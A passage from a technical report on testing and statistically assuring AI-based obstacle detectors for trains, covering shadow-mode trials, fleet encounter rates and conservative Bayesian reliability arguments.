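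A seven-month trial can leave out a whole season. If it runs from March to September, it will include little or no snow. If snow accounts for 2% of encounters over a full year and the detector misses half of these, snow alone adds one percentage point to its miss probability, which is the entire allowance under a 1% target. A full-year trial would include winter, but that winter might be mild.

### New versions of the detector

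Each update ends the trial of the current version. With yearly updates, the example fleet collects 500 encounters per version, enough to support a miss probability of 0.6%. With monthly updates, it collects about 42, enough to support only 7%. At either rate, the fleet can't support a miss probability of 10⁻³, however many years it runs.

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* reports that railway software is usually updated only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long. It predicts that learned components will change continually, for example when operation reveals an anomaly, when the surroundings change, or when the law requires new tests. It leaves open how to reuse earlier results when assessing a changed system. Conservative Bayesian arguments can carry over some of the evidence, but only under assumptions about how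 the new version relates to the old one.

The railway can replay shadow recordings to each new version, as it can with staged encounters. Since the detector never influenced the train, the new version produces the same output as if it had been on board. The fleet's recorded encounters therefore accumulate across versions, even though the detector's operating hours start again with each one. But recordings kept for testing must stay out of training, so the railway cannot also use them to improve the network on the obstacles it missed, which would be an obvious use of shadow data.

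The railway must also have kept the right recordings. If the sensors produce 100 megabytes a second, a train running 5,000 hours a year generates 1,800 terabytes, so a large fleet would probably store only short clips around a detection or a driver's reaction. Those clips would leave out the obstacles that the driver and the old version both missed, so the new version would never be tested on them.

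The railway could instead freeze one version and let a newer one run beside it, since neither controls the train. The frozen version would have its 3,000 encounters after six years, but by then the railway would probably want to put the newer one into service.

### Trials on trains in service

Recent rail trials have been far smaller than the example fleet. According to Railway PRO's *SBB and Siemens Mobility trial obstacle detection system* (2025), Swiss Federal Railways and Siemens scheduled a year-long trial on a single Zurich S-Bahn vehicle from 8 August 2025. The vehicle carried a camera, a radar, a thermal imaging camera and a GPS receiver. Railway Supply's *swiss rail tests obstacle detection system for safety* adds that the system records on open track and in yards and tunnels, in fog, snow and rain.

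Neither company appears to have published how many hours the vehicle ran or a miss rate. If the vehicle ran 5,000 hours at the example encounter rate, it had a 61% chance of meeting no obstacles. At one encounter per 120 hours, the highest estimate based on accident records, it would have met about 42. Railway News' *SBB-Siemens* reports that the partners will remove the equipment and delete the data after analysis. Deleting the data protects people's privacy, but later versions of the detector can't then be tested on the recordings.

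A Berlin trial announced by its partners in 2024 fits the definition of shadow mode well. Siemens Mobility describes a system that records in the background, unnoticed by drivers and passengers, and Railway Technology reports that a link to the emergency brake was planned only for later. Railway Gazette says that the partners will release selected data showing detected obstacles. These data could help other developers, but they cannot provide a miss rate because they exclude obstacles that the system missed completely. Siemens Mobility's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* describes a successor project, with more tests planned in daily operation on the Berlin S-Bahn and vehicle testing and validation scheduled for 2028.

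Siemens is also running field tests of its current detectors in normal service. According to Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways*, the system stores raw sensor data and detections, both of which are needed to review misses later. The company wants to use the data to improve sensor placement and to "confirm detection robustness throughout all seasons". The document gives no test hours, distances or miss rates. Without a count of the obstacles that were present, such tests can show that the equipment keeps working through the winter, but not what share of obstacles it detects.

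Railway Technology reports that a detector ran in shadow mode on a commuter train of the Toronto operator Metrolinx on several lines, and that the developers used the data to upgrade the system. The upgrade may well have improved the detector, but it also ended the run of the version that had collected the data. CORDIS's *improving autonomous object detection systems for trains* reports that the SMART2 project tested its on-board detector on a cargo train in service in Serbia. The project's headline range of well over two kilometres came from separate tests with known obstacles, in which two trackside detection systems supported the one on the train.

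Demonstrations in which the detector controls the train show that the whole chain from sensor to brake can work, which shadow mode cannot show. In the stabling tests that Europe's Rail describes, the train consistently stopped at least 15 m from buffer stops and other trains. Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania* says that the AutomatedTrain demonstration of September 2026 will inform standards and later approvals. But these demonstrations involved few obstacles, most of which the engineers knew about beforehand.

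### Encounter rates, false alarms and new scenarios

Available estimates of the encounter rate differ by a factor of more than 800, and even a small trial could narrow that range. Ten trains would run for 50,000 hours in a year and have about five encounters at the example rate, 65 at one per 770 hours, or 417 at one per 120 hours. The railway could easily distinguish these rates. Unseen obstacles would make the trial's estimate too low, but probably by much less than the current estimates differ. The railway may not need a lidar for this. The Transportation Research Board's *An Artificial Intelligence Aided Forward-Facing Camera Video Data Analytics System* proposes using video from forward-facing cameras to study trends in trespassing.

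False alarms are the easiest quantity to measure in shadow mode, because each one leaves an entry in the log and reviewers can check it against the recording. One train running for about seven months without a false alarm could show that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Within a year, six trains could test the proposed limit of one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours. Those trains should run on many lines, because false alarms tend to recur at the same places. Before letting the detector control a train, a railway can therefore find out whether the detector's threshold would cause too many stops.

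Developers can also find obstacles and conditions in the recordings that were missing from the scenario catalogue. For instance, the French railway scenes that Neumaier and colleagues labelled include raindrops on the lens. Bias or gaps in the sample matter little for this purpose, because developers can learn what to look for from one confirmed miss that the driver noticed. They can then stage thirty similar encounters on a test track to find out whether the miss was a single error or a weakness of the network.

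## Conservative Bayesian arguments

Scenario tests, simulation and shadow operation can all give an assessor some reason to trust a detector before it controls a train. The zero-failure bound does not use this evidence, so it requires the same 3/λ₀ hours from every supplier. Bayesian statistics can shorten the test by counting the earlier evidence towards the claim, but someone has to express that evidence as a probability.

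### Prior beliefs and their tails

Suppose an assessor believes that a detector fails dangerously either 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and gives odds of nine to one for the lower rate. The detector then runs for 8.3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure. It had a 92% chance of running that long without one at the lower rate, and a 44% chance at the higher rate. The result multiplies the odds by about 2.1, to 19 to one, which is a 95% probability of the lower rate. The example fleet would take 166 years to complete this test instead of 600, because the assessor was 90% sure of the lower rate at the start.

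In practice, an assessor cannot assume that a detector has only two possible failure rates. Assessors usually use a prior distribution that covers every possible rate, often one chosen to make the mathematics easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that specifying a complete distribution adds assumptions that the assessor cannot justify. Plentiful test data would outweigh these assumptions, but they dominate the result when a test produces few or no failures.

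*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses three Beta priors, all with an average failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The second column gives the paper's figures for the belief that the probability is below 10⁻⁴. The other two columns follow from the same priors.

| Prior | Belief in a value below 10⁻⁴ | Belief in a value below 10⁻⁶ | Predicted chance of 1,000 clean demands |
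|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 0.02% | 91% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 1% | 91% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 53% | 93% |

An assessor who knows only the mean failure probability has no reason to prefer one prior distribution with that mean over another, and a thousand demands without failure would hardly distinguish them. Yet the probabilities these distributions assign to a value below 10⁻⁶ differ by a factor of more than 2,000. For very low failure rates, the shape of the prior can therefore matter more than any test results.

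### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less from the assessor. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, where ε is well below the target p. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test that the failure rate meets the target.

The chance of a clean test, e^(−λT), falls as the failure rate λ rises. The belief θ may lie anywhere between 0 and ε. It helps the claim least if all of it lies at ε, where a clean test is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ would support the claim if it lay between ε and p, so the worst prior puts it above p. It puts it only just above p, because those are the unacceptable detectors most likely to survive the test. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the rate is at most p:

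θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Zhao and colleagues prove that two points are always enough for the worst prior, including when the test contains failures. Setting the confidence equal to c and solving for T gives

T = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

With c = 0.95, θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and p = 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is 0.747 and T is 8.3 × 10⁸ hours. The two-rate example above is therefore the worst case for that belief. The table varies θ and keeps ε at a tenth of the target.

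| Prior belief θ | Example fleet, for 10⁻⁹ per hour | Example fleet, for 10⁻⁷ per hour | Chance that a detector exactly at the target rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 654 years | 6.5 years | 4% |
| 80% | 346 years | 3.5 years | 18% |
| 90% | 166 years | 1.7 years | 44% |
| 94% | 43 years | 5 months | 81% |
| 95% | no test | no test | 100% |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more testing than the zero-failure bound requires, and one who starts with 95% needs none. Shorter tests pass more detectors that only just miss the target, as the last column shows. The 166-year test would pass almost half of them, so it relies on such detectors being rare.

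T also depends on ε. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the rate is at most half the target, the 10⁻⁹ test takes 299 years. If ε equals the target, T becomes infinite, because the two points of the worst prior then coincide and no test can distinguish them. A 90% belief that the detector meets its target is therefore no use by itself, and the assessor has to believe that the detector is considerably better than required.

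The same calculation works for encounters. To show that the miss probability is at most 10⁻³, an assessor who is already 90% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁴ needs 830 encounters without a miss instead of 3,000. For safe.trAIn's 1% target, an assessor who is 90% sure that the miss probability is at most 10⁻³ needs 83 encounters instead of 299, or about 21 hours on one track.

### Grounds for a 90% belief

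For conventional software, θ can represent confidence that the program has no dangerous faults, supported by formal proof and a disciplined process. Zhao and colleagues would start with the share of similar systems with similar proofs that turned out to be free of such faults in long service, then reduce that figure out of prudence. Setting ε to zero shortens the 10⁻⁹ test only from 166 to 149 years. The main advantage of considering that a program may be fault-free is that people can support this belief without measuring a tiny failure rate.

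A learned detector is certain to miss something, so the belief can only be that its rate lies below some positive ε. The most natural support for this belief would be a track record. If 29 comparable detectors had all been shown to have rates below ε, a railway could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such detectors do. But by the 3/λ₀ rule, the example fleet would need 6,000 years to confirm a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ for just one detector.

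Building the track record is feasible only for weak targets. To support a 90% belief in a miss probability of 10⁻³, the industry would have to test 29 detectors in 3,000 encounters each, or 87,000 in total. Each later detector tested against the 1% target would then need 216 fewer encounters, so the reduction would offset the initial 87,000 after about 400 detectors. All of these detectors would also have to be comparable, although they would have different training data and sensors and run on different railway lines.

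Prior confidence could also come from a simpler subsystem that prevents accidents when the learned part fails. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that the prior beliefs would have to be very strong, and suggests that part of the solution is safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. On a train, this could be the program that compares laser measurements with a map. Engineers might well write that program correctly, but a proof would cover only how it processes the points the lidar returns. If the lidar returns too few points from a person lying between the rails 700 m away, even correct software will not detect them. The argument is more promising for a depot run at 40 km/h.

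Simulation and scenario tests can also raise θ, within the limits of the simulator and the catalogue. But the assessor must not use the same evidence twice. If 3,000 staged encounters helped to justify the 90%, they cannot also count towards the test that follows.

That leaves expert judgement as the source of the prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points to formal methods of eliciting it, in which experts consider possible outcomes and say how surprising each would be. These methods let others inspect the judgement, but they do not uncover a pre-existing true prior. If several values of θ are defensible, the assessor should try them all. If the assessor should have started at 50% instead of 90%, the 166-year test would give a confidence of 68% instead of 95%.

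### Claims about a limited period

An assessor can also limit the claim to a short period of operation. The survival formula of Rushby and colleagues, which starts from a probability that software is fault-free, applies to any number of future flights. They note that an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before certification, too few to support a claim about the whole lifetime. Certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping and offer it as an explanation of how aviation certification already works.

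A railway could introduce a detector in the same way. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that its dangerous failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the detector has already run for a million hours without such a failure, perhaps in shadow mode. The worst prior again has two points, one at 10⁻⁸ and the other at the rate that makes it most likely that the detector survives the hours so far and then fails in the next stage.

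| Clean hours so far | Next stage | Worst-case chance of no dangerous failure in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 96.4% |
| 2 million | 2 million | 95.4% |
| 4 million | 4 million | 93.5% |
| 1 million | 5 million | 89.4% |

The last row is for a railway that skips the stages and runs the whole example fleet for a year. Staging limits how many trains run with a bad detector before anyone finds out, but it does not remove the risk. If the first stage goes badly, the railway learns of it through an accident or a near miss.

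The chance of no dangerous failure falls from stage to stage because a detector with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour will eventually fail. For software that is fault-free with 90% probability, the chance would be at least 97.4% at every doubling, however large the fleet became. Over 20 years of the example fleet's operation, a detector with a rate of 10⁻⁸ has only a 37% chance of no dangerous failure. The railway can repeat the argument for each new stage, but cannot use it to support a claim about the whole service life.

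A 3.6% chance of failure in the first million hours corresponds to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which meets a target of 10⁻⁷ but is 37 times too high for 10⁻⁹. This prediction averages over the possible failure rates, and bringing the average below a target takes less testing than becoming confident that the true rate is below it. With the earlier 90% belief that the rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰, the worst-case average falls to 10⁻⁹ after 4.4 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, or about nine years of the example fleet. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes 166 years. After nine years, there could still be a 4% chance that the true rate is 24 times the target, and an authority would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

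Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that links staged increases in a fleet of road vehicles to predictions from conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The predictions cover a fixed period ahead, so the decision to enlarge the fleet can depend on the worst-case probability of operating through the next period without an accident.

### When clean tests lower confidence

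All of these calculations assume independent failures. In two papers, Salako and Zhao instead let the assessor be unsure whether failures are independent. They describe the system by its probability of failing on any one test and its probability of failing again immediately after a failure. The tests are independent if these probabilities are equal, but if the second is higher, both failures and successes cluster. In the extreme case, every later result matches the first. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests, the same as its chance of passing one.

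Salako and Zhao give their three Beta priors a 5% belief in positive correlation and 5% in negative correlation. As clean tests accumulate, confidence at first stays close to the result for independent tests, then peaks and declines towards zero. The belief in negative correlation has almost no effect. In the later paper, they find the same rise and fall for an assessor who states only a 75% belief in a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and wants to confirm 10⁻⁴.

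A train example shows why this happens. Let φ be the belief in perfect positive correlation, and let the other symbols keep their meaning, now per encounter. After n clean encounters, the worst-case confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + φ(1 − p) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

As n grows, every term shrinks except φ(1 − p). With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴, p = 10⁻³ and φ = 0.01, confidence reaches 95% after about 1,000 encounters, compared with 830 for independent tests. It peaks at 98% after about 4,400, then falls back to 90% after 23,000 and to 38% after 50,000.

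This decline makes sense because a detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 should have missed about five in 50,000 encounters. If it has missed none, the assessor has to consider whether all the staged obstacles were easy, or whether reviewers overlooked the misses. Confidence also declines because the assessor has specified so little about their prior beliefs. If the 90% includes a justified 10% belief that the miss probability is below 10⁻⁶, confidence after 50,000 clean encounters is still about 91%.

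For a system that may be free of faults, clean tests never undermine confidence, because a fault-free system would pass any number of them. Salako and Zhao's example is a nuclear protection system, with a 70% belief that it has no faults. They do not think that software based on machine learning could be fault-free. They also show that when a system cannot be perfect, a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim that clean tests support. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. A 0.35% belief that the tests are positively correlated raises that figure to 0.1.

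A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more tests without failures. Instead of waiting for the detector to fail, testers can check that the staged encounters include obstacles that other detectors miss, and plant known misses in the recordings to see whether reviewers find them.

### Predictions and the effect of a failure

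Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into several intervals and states how strongly they believe the true value lies in each. Every prior that matches those beliefs defines a separate inference problem, and the paper derives the lowest probability, across all these problems, that the system handles its next m demands without a failure.

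Salako and Muhammad's example compares this with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to values below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the same assurance takes 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold increase comes from dropping the smooth shape of the uniform curve, for which the assessor had no evidence. The example fleet has about 46 encounters a month. Staging 4,602 encounters on one track would take 12 weeks, and staging 46,861 would take more than two years.

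If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. These figures include the failure and are based on the assumption that repairing the fault has not changed the system's reliability. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that this is more cautious than restarting the test from zero after the repair.

With the simple belief θ, a single failure can be far more damaging. If the assessor allows that a good detector might never fail, the worst prior puts all of θ on a failure rate of zero. One miss then rules out every good detector, and confidence falls permanently to zero. To avoid this, the assessor needs a floor, the lowest failure rate that any such detector could achieve. It helps here that a learned detector is certain to miss something. Salako and Muhammad (2026) mention comparisons of pedestrian detectors in which even the best kept making errors, and suggest that such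 results could support a small positive floor.

Even then, confidence recovers slowly after a miss. With a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 90% prior belief that the detector achieves 10⁻⁸, and a floor of 10⁻⁹, one miss during the test raises the total needed for 95% confidence from 1.7 to 10.8 years of the example fleet's operation. A classical test that allows one failure needs 9.5 years. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the total rises to 25 years. A lower floor increases the total because it allows good detectors to have such low miss rates that the observed miss more strongly suggests a bad detector.

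### Records that omit the type of failure

In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider what happens if the log records that the system made an error but not which kind. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car, which may intervene needlessly or fail to intervene, much as a train detector may raise a false alarm or miss an obstacle. The assessor is 90% sure that the monitor's total error probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker limit. As long as there are no errors, being unable to tell the two kinds apart makes no difference.

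Suppose the monitor makes one error, either a needless intervention or a failure to intervene, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the log does not record the type, restoring 95% confidence takes roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions. If the type is known and the assessor has a separate floor for each type, it takes about 10¹³, or 1,000 times as many. If the type is known but the assessor has a floor only for the two types together, no number is enough, because all the errors of a good monitor could be needless interventions, and one failure to intervene would then prove that this monitor is not good.

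An assessor who knows less about the error can therefore be more confident, even though each calculation is the worst case for its own data. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every type the error could have been and taking the lowest. A railway can avoid the problem by keeping the recordings. At ten decisions a second, the example fleet would make 9 × 10¹¹ decisions in five years. But successive frames are far from independent, and Salako and Muhammad accept that their assumption of independence holds only approximately.

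### Evidence from before a change

CBI can also reuse hours that a detector ran under different conditions, if the assessor has reason to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has run through autumn and winter and is about to run through spring and summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. On this basis, the paper adopts a 90% belief that the car's failure probability is no higher in summer than in winter. It also assumes, for each season, an 80% belief that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per scenario. The claim to be supported is that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³ per scenario.

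With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the reported worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In the calculations, those 1,000 can replace about 120 summer scenarios. Further winter scenarios increase the confidence very little.

The true gain may be smaller. The paper omits its proof, and a prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives only about 85% where the paper gives 89.9%. This prior includes a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer. The 90% belief allows this, and no amount of winter driving can rule it out.

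For a railway, the change will more often be for the worse. Nobody could claim that a detector tested only in summer will work at least as well in winter. Retraining the network raises the same difficulty, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to later work. Zhao and colleagues do allow for a new version by letting the assessor state a belief about the failure rates before and after the update. Running both versions on the same recorded encounters could support the belief that the new one is no worse, but only for the kinds of obstacles in the recordings.
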